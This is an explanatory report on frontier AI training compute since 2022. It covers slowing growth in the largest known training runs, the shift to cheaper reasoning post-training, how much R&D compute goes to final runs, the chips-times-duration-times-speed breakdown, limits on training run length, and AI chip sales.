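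Secrecy surely explains some of the gap. But it can't explain all of it, because Anthropic, one of the developers with the most computing capacity, says most of its 2026 models were below 10²⁶.

Another possible reading is that growth hasn't slowed much since 2025, because it was never 5×/year outside xAI. OpenAI's largest runs grew about 3.2×/year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, using the higher estimate, and about 2.5×/year from there to GPT-6 Astra. These two rates are too uncertain to tell apart. On this view, xAI moved ahead of the other labs with a record run in February 2025, and OpenAI took more than a year to surpass that run.

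### Why does the dashboard still show 5×/year?

The 5×/year growth rate for frontier language models on Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard is an average over almost seven years, so it is consistent with a recent slowdown. If compute had grown 5×/year from January 2020 to mid-2025 and only 2×/year after that, the average up to November 2026 would be 4.2×/year, still inside Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4 to 6.

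The trend may also contain very little data from 2026. Epoch AI says the trend among the five largest models has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. At 5×/year, that takes 5.7 years, so a line that starts in January 2020 would reach it in autumn 2025. By November 2026, the line would have risen about 60,000-fold. The 10,000 is a round number, so this is only a hint. But Epoch AI researcher Josh You also wrote, in a note about the 4–5×/year trend in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), that Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

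The trend line is fitted only to models with compute estimates. If the newest models lack estimates, the fitted rate mostly reflects earlier years and will stay near 5×/year however large the missing runs were.

The gap in compute estimates was already large in mid-2025. Of the 33 models in Epoch AI's list, eight have no compute estimate, and none of the models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has a high-precision one. The models with high-precision estimates come from companies that publish more details, such as Meta and Nvidia, or from xAI, whose owner talks about its hardware in public. The record since early 2025 therefore depends partly on which companies disclose information about their training runs.

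McCandlish acknowledged that even Anthropic's limited disclosure hurt the company competitively, but thought the subject had become too important to stay silent about. To fit a trend, researchers would need far more than an upper limit for most of one company's models. They would need the compute and finish date of each company's largest run, including runs behind unreleased models.

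## Why did the best models stop being the largest?

The best models stopped being the largest because developers found ways to improve a model that took less compute than a bigger pre-training run. From about September 2024, they used new post-training methods to train models to reason through problems, and at first these methods needed very little compute. A company could then release the best model of its time without coming close to the record for training compute.

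When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it was the leading model and had the largest known training run. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released between then and September 2025 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. A threefold increase over those two and a half years would be growth of less than 1.6× per year. Over roughly the same period, from GPT-4 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known run grew 3.9× per year.

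The estimates in Epoch AI's list of large models fit this description. GPT-4o used about 1.8 times GPT-4's compute, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.7 times and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.6 times, while Grok 3 used 22 times. Some of these estimates are very rough. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figure is based on Anthropic's comment that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which could mean anything from half to almost five times GPT-4's compute.

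GPT-4.5 is a better example of a large model that didn't lead than Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the example Epoch AI uses. GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times GPT-4's compute, yet in OpenAI's launch material it did worse than o3-mini, a small reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much to use. Epoch AI describes Behemoth as above the threefold threshold, but its list gives the model a preliminary 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 2.5 times GPT-4's compute.

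The best models improved faster even as growth in the compute used to train them slowed. Epoch AI found that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

### Did GPT-5 use less compute than GPT-4.5?

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest case of a leading model trained with less compute than an earlier one. Epoch AI's median estimate of its training compute is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 2.4 times GPT-4's. That would make GPT-5 the first main model in the GPT series trained with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

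OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's training compute, and the estimate depends on an assumption about how much reinforcement learning the company did. For OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the base model. If GPT-5's base model took as much compute as GPT-4o (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP), a total of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would mean that reinforcement learning used 32% as much, slightly above that range.

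Reinforcement learning would have to use far more compute than that for GPT-5's total to exceed GPT-4.5's. With the same base model, GPT-5 would reach the more likely GPT-4.5 figure of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP only if reinforcement learning used more than four times as much compute as pre-training. With the lower GPT-4.5 figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, reinforcement learning would need only about 70% as much compute as pre-training, and the two models would be almost equally likely to have used more compute overall.

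Evidence about GPT-4.5's hardware supports the higher figure. Epoch AI's low-end estimate of the model's cost assumed 40,000 H100s running for 90 days. Even at 30% utilisation, that comes to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice the median estimate for GPT-5. So GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much less.

### Why post-training was the cheaper way to improve

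Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. The methods also let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

Epoch AI illustrates this with two budgets. The first is for a model like GPT-4.5, with $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. The second is for a model that reaches the same performance with $20 million for pre-training and the same $2 million for post-training, because its post-training methods are better. The last two columns of the table show what it would cost to triple one stage and leave the other unchanged.

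| Methods | Pre-training | Post-training | Total | Extra cost of tripling post-training | Extra cost of tripling pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million | $4 million | $400 million |
| Reasoning | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million | $4 million | $40 million |

A developer with the first budget could triple post-training by increasing that budget 2%, while tripling pre-training would require roughly tripling it. If the two steps bring similar gains, expanding post-training is clearly the better choice.

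The budgets are only illustrative. Epoch AI estimated the tenfold saving from limited data, and it varies by benchmark. GPT-5 also may not have cost $22 million, since 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $50 million at the price per FLOP implied by Epoch AI's Grok 4 figures.

The new stage was cheap for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with benchmark scores close to those of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that R1's reinforcement learning cost around $1 million and used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 20% of the compute used to pre-train its base model. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra reached similar scores with about 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning, less than 1% of its base model's pre-training compute, although it was also trained on R1's written reasoning.

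OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, which it had already trained, because doing so would have taken too long, according to Epoch AI. A larger model takes more time and compute to generate the attempts that reinforcement learning depends on. OpenAI would also have needed more experiments, and possibly more high-quality training problems than it had.

OpenAI was under pressure to release a new model. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model also costs less to serve to users, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then trained a smaller one to imitate it (distillation).

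### Why post-training couldn't keep growing so fast

Post-training compute could grow very quickly only while it was a small part of the total. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, almost certainly counting only reasoning training, and OpenAI announced it just four months later. Suppose a developer starts with the $22 million budget above, keeps pre-training fixed and increases post-training tenfold every four months:

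| Months | Pre-training | Post-training | Total | Growth in the total over four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million | |
| 4 | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million | 1.8-fold |
| 8 | $20 million | $200 million | $220 million | 5.5-fold |
| 12 | $20 million | $2 billion | $2.02 billion | 9.2-fold |

The first tenfold increase in post-training compute less than doubles the total training compute budget, but the third multiplies it by nine. After that, post-training compute can grow only about as fast as the developer's total budget, which Epoch AI estimated was growing around 4× per year.

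How soon post-training compute would reach 10²⁶ FLOP depends on where it started. If it started at DeepSeek-R1's 6 × 10²³ FLOP and grew tenfold every three to five months, it would take 7 to 11 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on post-training but that they were working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

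Growth could also stall earlier for lack of suitable problems. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and it was unclear how well the gains would carry over to other kinds of work.

Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5. Once tripling post-training took nearly as much compute as tripling the whole budget, scaling post-training alone would no longer save much, and training compute would probably return to its earlier trend, though perhaps not for long. If the newspaper figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, it confirms the prediction about GPT-6.

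### Had larger pre-training runs stopped paying off?

A more pessimistic explanation was that developers turned to post-training because larger pre-training runs had stopped working well. In late 2024, news reports said scaling was dead, and GPT-4.5's cool reception a few months later seemed to confirm it. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believed OpenAI itself judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

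The smaller models that beat GPT-4.5 also had better post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow tried to separate the two using Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Training methods had little time to improve between releases, so differences in the models' scores should mostly come from compute.

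tmychow fitted a line to these models' benchmark scores and extended it to GPT-4.5, assuming ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the line predicted, or better. This suggests that pre-training still brought the usual gains and that people were disappointed because they compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and o3-mini instead of the original GPT-4.

But the test is limited because it extends the line to more than six times the compute of the largest Llama model, and because OpenAI's post-training improved between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which would raise the newer model's scores independently of its size.

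Even if the trend held, each further improvement of the same size costs about ten times as much as the last. Larger runs can therefore be a bad purchase when something cheaper is available, even if they deliver the same gains as before. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, made a similar point when he wrote that scaling up pre-training was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

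#### Were there enough chips?

The other explanation is that companies lacked the hardware for the next increase in scale. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern of earlier GPT models, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You told Transformer that such a run would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more, when OpenAI had around 500,000 for everything, including experiments and serving users.

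The hardware method gives a similar result. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 325,000 H100s for 90 days, or 200,000 for almost five months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) later put OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 at 386,000 H100-equivalents, which is lower than You's figure and would make the shortage worse. A 90-day run would have used more than four-fifths of that capacity, which OpenAI could hardly have spared without shutting down most of its other work.

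The chips would also have needed to be in one place, or the company would have had to train across several sites, which is less efficient. In 2025, xAI's Colossus was thought to be the only data centre large enough.

The chip shortage eased quickly. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and the same run would have needed less than a fifth of them. At the rate Lee calculated, the largest data centre of that time could have completed the run in about two months. A lack of chips is therefore a good explanation for GPT-5 but a weaker one for any small models of late 2026.

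xAI's results show that hardware wasn't the whole story even in 2025. The company had the chips and used them, but Grok 4 wasn't clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, whose 2023 analysis had found a slowdown in training compute, thought that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result because better algorithms are harder to come by than money.

The two explanations are fairly compatible. Pre-training seems to have kept working, but in 2024 and 2025 a much larger run would have tied up most of a company's chips for a gain that post-training could achieve with far less compute.

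#### Reasons to return to larger models

tmychow expected developers to return to larger pre-training runs because of what customers would want. Reinforcement learning improves particular skills, so covering many kinds of work takes a lot of it, and training in one area can make a model worse in another. Reasoning models also generate long chains of text before they answer. A larger model that needs less text to reach the same answer can eventually be cheaper to run.

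There were some signs of this in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that GPT-6 Astra, the model with the highest reported training compute, led the Epoch Capabilities Index in mid-September. Anthropic charged about five times more for Claude Mythos than for earlier models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd took this as some evidence that Mythos was about five times larger. But prices also reflect demand and profit margins, so they are a weak guide to size and a weaker one to training compute.

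The best models are still not always the largest. Some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, under five times what GPT-4 took more than three years earlier.

### What a count of final runs leaves out

Most of the compute used to develop a model isn't counted in its training compute, which covers only the final run. That figure leaves out small tests, failed attempts, models that the company never releases, and "derisking runs", which check the training recipe before the company commits to the full expense.

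These experiments have come to require more compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year.

Compute is harder to account for when larger models produce training data for smaller ones. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10²⁰ FLOP for reinforcement learning, a tiny amount, but it was first trained on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Its total includes none of the compute OpenAI used to train o3-mini. Epoch AI suspects that the ordinary version of Grok 3 also learned from reasoning models' output, because it does well on a hard mathematics exam.

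It isn't clear how to count the compute of a large model that produces training data for smaller ones. If a company uses one large model to produce data for five smaller ones, adding the large model's compute to each of the five would count it five times. This problem doesn't affect every small model. Amodei has said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

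#### How much of research compute goes to final runs?

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The figures for OpenAI come from press reports of documents shown to investors.

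| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted each model's training compute into dollars using assumed ranges for utilisation and chip prices. They matched the spending in each period to models released one quarter later, since a company pays to develop a model before releasing it.

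The percentages are uncertain, but final runs remain a minority of the R&D total under any reasonable assumption. OpenAI's reported spending included $1 billion as one year's share of a research compute cost that the company spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion. If it was four years, the R&D total would be $7 billion and the final-run share about 7%.

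MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share is about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

Final training runs also account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips sit idle more during other research, when jobs fail or researchers stop to fix errors. If OpenAI's other research ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs' 9.6% share of spending would correspond to about 18% of FLOP.

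Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to use a larger share of their compute for final runs, because they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this expectation, and according to Anthropic it had also collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to learn from. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the expectation is right.

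### How the trend can slow while development grows

Growth in final runs depends on two things, which multiply:

growth in final-run compute = growth in R&D compute × change in the final-run share

Suppose a company's R&D compute grows 4×/year for two years while the share going to final runs falls from 10% to 2.5%. Total R&D compute rises 16-fold, but final-run compute rises only 4-fold, or 2×/year. An outsider who counted only final runs would see growth drop by half, even though the company's R&D compute was still growing 4×/year. If the company also split its final-run compute among more models, the compute used to train its largest model would grow even more slowly.

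Something like this probably happened at OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, based on press reports of the company's projections. Over roughly the same period, the training compute for the company's main new model fell from about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5 to 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. GPT-5's final training run would have cost about $50 million, or around half a percent of the 2025 budget.

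Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's compute spending has been growing about 4×/year, compared with 3×/year at OpenAI. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $100 million at Grok 4's price, so training a typical 2026 Claude model took at most about 2% of Anthropic's R&D compute for those six months.

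The rest of that compute can still make models better. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of research:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

In this model, quadrupling R&D compute makes software progress 1.9 times as fast, even if the company hires nobody and every final run stays the same size. The 1.9 is a rough estimate because the model's exponents are assumptions. Tadepalli argues that more R&D compute accounts for a large part of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which METR had attributed mostly to AI doing the research.

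The share can also rise again. If the company in the earlier example raised the final run's share of its R&D compute from 2.5% back to 10% in one year, while its total R&D compute grew 4×, the compute used for the final run would grow 16×.

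## How much of the growth came from more chips, longer runs and faster chips?

A company can enlarge a training run by using more chips, running them for longer, or getting more useful operations per second from each chip. Since 2018, more chips have accounted for about 40% of the growth in frontier training compute, longer runs for about a third, and faster chips for the rest, according to Epoch AI. This lengthening probably can't continue for much more than a few years. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth of 5×/year would fall to about 3.6×/year.

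### How the three factors combine

The split follows from the hardware method of estimating compute:

training compute = number of chips × running time × useful speed per chip

Useful speed is the chip's peak speed multiplied by utilisation. Because the three factors multiply, so do their annual growth rates, and the logarithms of those rates add. A factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three. If a company doubles both its number of chips and its running time while useful speed stays the same, compute grows fourfold and each of those two factors accounts for half of the growth.

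The table applies this to GPT-3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The Llama chip count comes from Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. The running time assumes 40% utilisation.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | Increase | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 16,384 | 1.6-fold | 10% |
| Running time | 14.8 days | 68 days | 4.6-fold | 32% |
| Useful speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ | 16-fold | 58% |
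| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 121-fold | 100% |

More chips explain little of this increase, partly because GPT-3 used so many for its time. Rahman's highest chip count for 2016 is 800. If the count had grown steadily from there to Meta's 16,384, it would have been 3,000 to 4,000 in 2020, well under half of what OpenAI used. GPT-3 also ran at only 20% utilisation, so later models could improve on it a lot. Comparing two models can therefore give a very different breakdown of the growth from the trend across many models.

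### The split since 2018

Epoch AI fitted a separate growth trend to each factor for frontier models released since 2018, and estimated the uncertainty with 500 bootstrap samples.

| Factor | Growth, ×/year (10th to 90th percentile) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 (1.50–1.91) | 40% |
| Running time | 1.53 (1.37–1.71) | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41 (1.36–1.48) | 27% |

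The three rates multiply to 3.65×/year, less than the 4.17×/year that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute. They differ because some models are missing data, and each trend uses only the models that have a figure for that factor. When Epoch AI multiplied the factors only for models with all three figures, it got 4.27×/year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17×/year.

Epoch AI left out utilisation because it had estimates for only 22 models. Among those, utilisation rose about 1.1×/year, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2, and would account for about 7% of the growth. At that pace it would double in about seven years, and it can't exceed 100%, so it couldn't drive growth for long.

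The split among the three factors is fairly stable. Using the five largest models instead of the ten largest raises the share from more chips to 48%, but that difference isn't statistically significant. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed from 1.4× to 1.6× per year. The likely reason is Nvidia's V100, which came out in mid-2017 and was about eight times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

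Data on computers instead of models give similar results. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest for AI when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. The number of chips and the 16-bit speed per chip each grew 1.6× per year. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Three of the paper's four authors were affiliated with Epoch AI.

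Cost estimates also fit Epoch AI's split, in which chips and running time together grew 2.6×/year. Costs would grow at the same rate if the price of an hour on a frontier chip stayed roughly constant. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the hardware and energy cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4×/year since 2016, or 2.6×/year at cloud rental prices. This is mainly a consistency check, because they used Epoch AI's database.

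None of these studies shows whether the contributions of more chips, longer runs and faster chips changed after 2022. Epoch AI fitted one trend per factor to the whole period and did not test whether any trend changed partway through. Its *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, an apparently preliminary analysis, covers 42 frontier language models since 2020, but only 19 had figures for both compute and running time. Dividing those 19 at ChatGPT's release would leave too few on each side to compare three growth rates.

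### How much came from less precise arithmetic?

Part of the gain in chip speed came from the switch to less precise arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, 16-bit arithmetic on circuits designed for AI is on average about 11 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit arithmetic is about 13 times as fast. These formats and circuits account for about half of the improvement in chip performance since they appeared.

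In the split above, this gain seems to count as faster chips. When Epoch AI estimates compute from hardware, it uses the chip's peak speed in the format the developer trained with. If it doesn't know the format, it normally assumes 16-bit arithmetic on chips that benefit from it.

Epoch AI estimates that lower precision gave an eightfold improvement over ten years, or about 1.23×/year. If training compute grew 4×/year over the same period, lower precision accounts for roughly 15% of the growth.

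The switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic adds less. For the leading company-owned systems in Pilz and colleagues' data, speed per chip grew 1.50×/year at 16 bits and 1.65×/year in each chip's fastest format. The ratio of these rates, about 1.1×/year, is an upper limit on the switch's contribution because developers don't always train in the fastest format.

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that earlier formats became the default within five years. On that pattern, 8-bit training would be standard by about 2028. However, Epoch AI could identify the format for only 272 of 837 models, and the formats of many prominent recent models are unknown. Each switch to a new format also gives only a one-time gain. Training in 4-bit arithmetic might come next, but it is still difficult to keep stable.

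### Why can't runs keep getting longer?

Training runs for frontier language models have become about 1.4× longer each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Epoch AI based this estimate on 38 models that were among the five largest at release. Across all notable models since 2010, it found that runs lengthened by only 1.2× a year. The split above gives 1.53× a year, but it covers a longer period and the ten largest models, and the two intervals overlap, so the difference doesn't show that the trend slowed.

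A run that is too long wastes money because chips and training methods keep improving. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagine a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting early gives more training time, while starting late gives better chips and methods. If the developer starts L years before the deadline, and value for money improves at a continuous rate g, then:

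effective compute by the deadline ∝ L × e^(−gL)

A longer run raises the first term but lowers the second, because the chips and methods are older. The product is largest when L = 1/g.

With only chip improvements, the 2022 estimate of g was 0.281 per year, so the best length was about 3.6 years. Including better training methods cut it to 1.2 years. Epoch AI's newer figures are 3×/year for methods and 1.35×/year for chip performance per dollar:

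g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40

L = 1 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because progress in methods is hard to measure. If methods improved only 2×/year, the best run length would be about 12 months, and at 6×/year it would be under 6 months. The estimate is less sensitive to the chip figure. Epoch AI later measured growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49×/year since 2023, which would shorten the best run only to 8.0 months.

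The limit is also soft. The next table uses the formula to compare other run lengths with the best one.

| Run length | Effective compute, compared with an 8.6-month run |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A company would lose only about 6% by training for a year, so it could easily exceed 8.6 months if it had another reason to. An 18-month run would be much harder to justify.

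Chips improve in generations, not smoothly as the model assumes, so a developer who waits three months may get no better hardware. This probably matters little, since methods make up almost four-fifths of g. The model's assumption that the training method is fixed at the start is a more serious problem. Developers can add new post-training methods after a long pre-training run, so they may lose less by starting early than the formula implies.

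Other considerations favour shorter runs. A developer that rents chips can wait and then rent a larger number for a shorter time. Uncertainty about future chips and budgets makes long commitments risky. Hardware also fails, and when Meta trained OPT-175B, failures kept the model from training continuously for more than one or two days.

Growing budgets are another reason to delay a training run, because a developer that starts later has more money for chips. In the 2022 analysis, accounting for budget growth cut the best run length to 6.5 months. But a developer that can add new chips during a run doesn't have to delay the start to benefit from a larger budget. A calculation added to the analysis in May 2026 allows for this and gives 10.2 months. Epoch AI's 8.6-month estimate leaves out budget growth for the same reason.

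If the length of frontier training runs keeps growing 1.4× per year, it would reach 8.6 months in about May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If the practical limit were 12 months instead, runs would reach it only a year later.

### What happens to growth when runs stop getting longer?

If training compute is growing 5×/year and run length contributes 1.4×/year of that, the rest is:

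5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.6×/year

The doubling time would rise from 5.2 to 6.5 months. Over four years, compute would grow about 160-fold instead of 625-fold.

The true figure could be lower. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI calculated how much compute each model's hardware could have supplied in exactly one year, which removes the effect of longer runs. That amount grew 3.2×/year (90% interval 2.3 to 4.3), while actual training compute grew 4.8×/year. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing speed needed for the largest runs grew 3.4×/year. In the split since 2018, the number of chips and their speed together contributed growth of only 2.4×/year, though missing data probably make that figure too low.

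A limit on run length can't explain the slow growth in known records since Grok 4. Even if runs had stopped getting longer in August 2025, the earliest date in Epoch AI's interval, growth of 3.6× a year would have taken the record from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ in 15 months, almost three times the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

#### Can companies make up the difference?

To keep compute growing 5×/year without lengthening training runs, companies would have to increase the number of chips per run about 2.4×/year instead of 1.7×, assuming chip speed kept improving at the same pace.

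One way to sustain growth in training compute is to build larger data centres faster. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3×/year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. AI hardware also does about 40% more computation per unit of energy each year. Together, these trends imply that computing capacity at the largest site grows about 3.2×/year. That would nearly support training compute growth of 3.6×/year, but not 5×/year, unless companies also gave a larger share of each site to a single run.

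Companies may have room for larger training runs. Pilz and colleagues estimated that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the computing speed that the largest training runs needed. The real margin was probably smaller, because they used each system's speed in its fastest number format, even if developers trained in a slower one. Companies also need much of that capacity for experiments and for serving users.

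The other way is to spread a run across several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This removes the limit set by the largest data centre, but the sites need fast connections between them. The number of chips used per run still can't grow faster than the company's total stock indefinitely, because each run would take a larger share until it used every chip.

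## What do chip sales and company computing fleets show since 2022?

AI chip sales showed the clearest change after ChatGPT's release. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, then about 2.5× a year from 2024. OpenAI's computing capacity grew faster than chip sales in 2024 and 2025, roughly quadrupling each year.

Chip sales and fleet sizes measure training compute only indirectly. A company's fleet, meaning all the chips it owns or rents, sets only an upper limit on the size of its training runs. Even the largest runs are usually much smaller than that limit, because the company also needs chips for experiments and for serving users.

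Fleet data have the advantage that more of the information is public. Chip makers publish their revenue, and OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can supply, while the leading companies say little about individual training runs. The table lists the main measures. All the rates come from Epoch AI except the last, which is Vladimir Nesov's estimate.

| Measure | What it counts | Period | Growth, ×/year |
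|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter | 2023 | About 6 |
| Chip sales | The same | 2024 to 2026 | About 2.5 |
| World stock | All AI chips sold so far | 2025 | About 3 |
| OpenAI's fleet | Chips the company can use for any purpose | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | About 4 |
| Largest data centre | Chips at one site, whoever uses them | Since August 2024 | About 3.3 |
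| Largest training systems | Chips that can work together on one run | 2022 to 2026 | About 3.5 |

### The surge in chip sales

Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's new H100 chip. It estimates chip sales from company revenue and analyst reports, which makes it possible to separate the number of chips from how powerful they are. The estimates cover years before 2024 only for Nvidia and Google, so the next table leaves out the other chip makers.

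| Quarter | New sales (H100-equivalents) | Compared with a year earlier | Total sold since the start of 2022 | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 91,000 | | 283,000 | |
| Q4 2023 | 534,000 | 5.9× | 1.6 million | 5.6× |
| Q4 2024 | 1.5 million | 2.8× | 5.6 million | 3.6× |
| Q3 2025 | 3.2 million | 3.1× | 13.5 million | 3.3× |

Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many AI chips in the last quarter of 2023 as a year earlier, and the average chip was 2.2 times as powerful because the H100 had largely replaced the A100, so the total computing power sold grew 5.8-fold. Demand after ChatGPT's release is a good explanation for the larger number of chips. It explains less of the gain in power per chip, since Nvidia was already selling small numbers of H100s in the third quarter of 2022, before the release. Strong demand may have sped up the switch to H100s, but some of the growth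 would probably have happened without ChatGPT.

The new chips also took time to affect training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's chips went into use 1.5 to 6 months after Nvidia recorded their sale. The developer then has to train and test a model before releasing it, so most of the surge could only have affected models released in 2024 or later. For example, xAI's Colossus data centre reached about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and xAI released Grok 3 five months later.

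Sales growth may have slowed further within the period since 2024. Epoch AI found some evidence of this, but the slowdown was not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

Google's chips, called TPUs, show no such lull. Their supplier Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is about 2.5 times the estimate for Google's chips a year earlier, in line with the overall trend.

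### Why did the estimate fall from 3.3× to 2.5×?

As of January 2026, Epoch AI's published growth rate since 2022 was 3.3× per year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The October 2026 figure of 2.5× per year is lower mainly because it starts in 2024, after the surge.

The older estimate comes from a single line fitted to quarterly sales from 2022 onwards, so it averages one year of very fast growth with the slower growth before and after it. Sixfold growth for a year followed by 2.5×/year for 21 months averages 3.4×/year, close to the January figure. The two estimates are therefore compatible, but only the newer one describes the current pace.

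Epoch AI describes its January estimate as growth in total available computing capacity, but the method measures growth in quarterly sales. Total capacity adds up the sales of many quarters, so it responds more slowly to a change in pace. In the table above, growth in new sales fell from 5.9× in 2023 to 2.8× in 2024, while total capacity still grew 3.6×. The totals leave out chips from before 2022, so they overstate growth in capacity, especially in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5×/year, growth in total capacity should gradually fall towards the same rate.

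Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips from all makers combined about tripled in 2025, to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Not all of these were running by the end of the year. Assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use, about 16 million were in operation, and assuming two quarters, about 12 million were.

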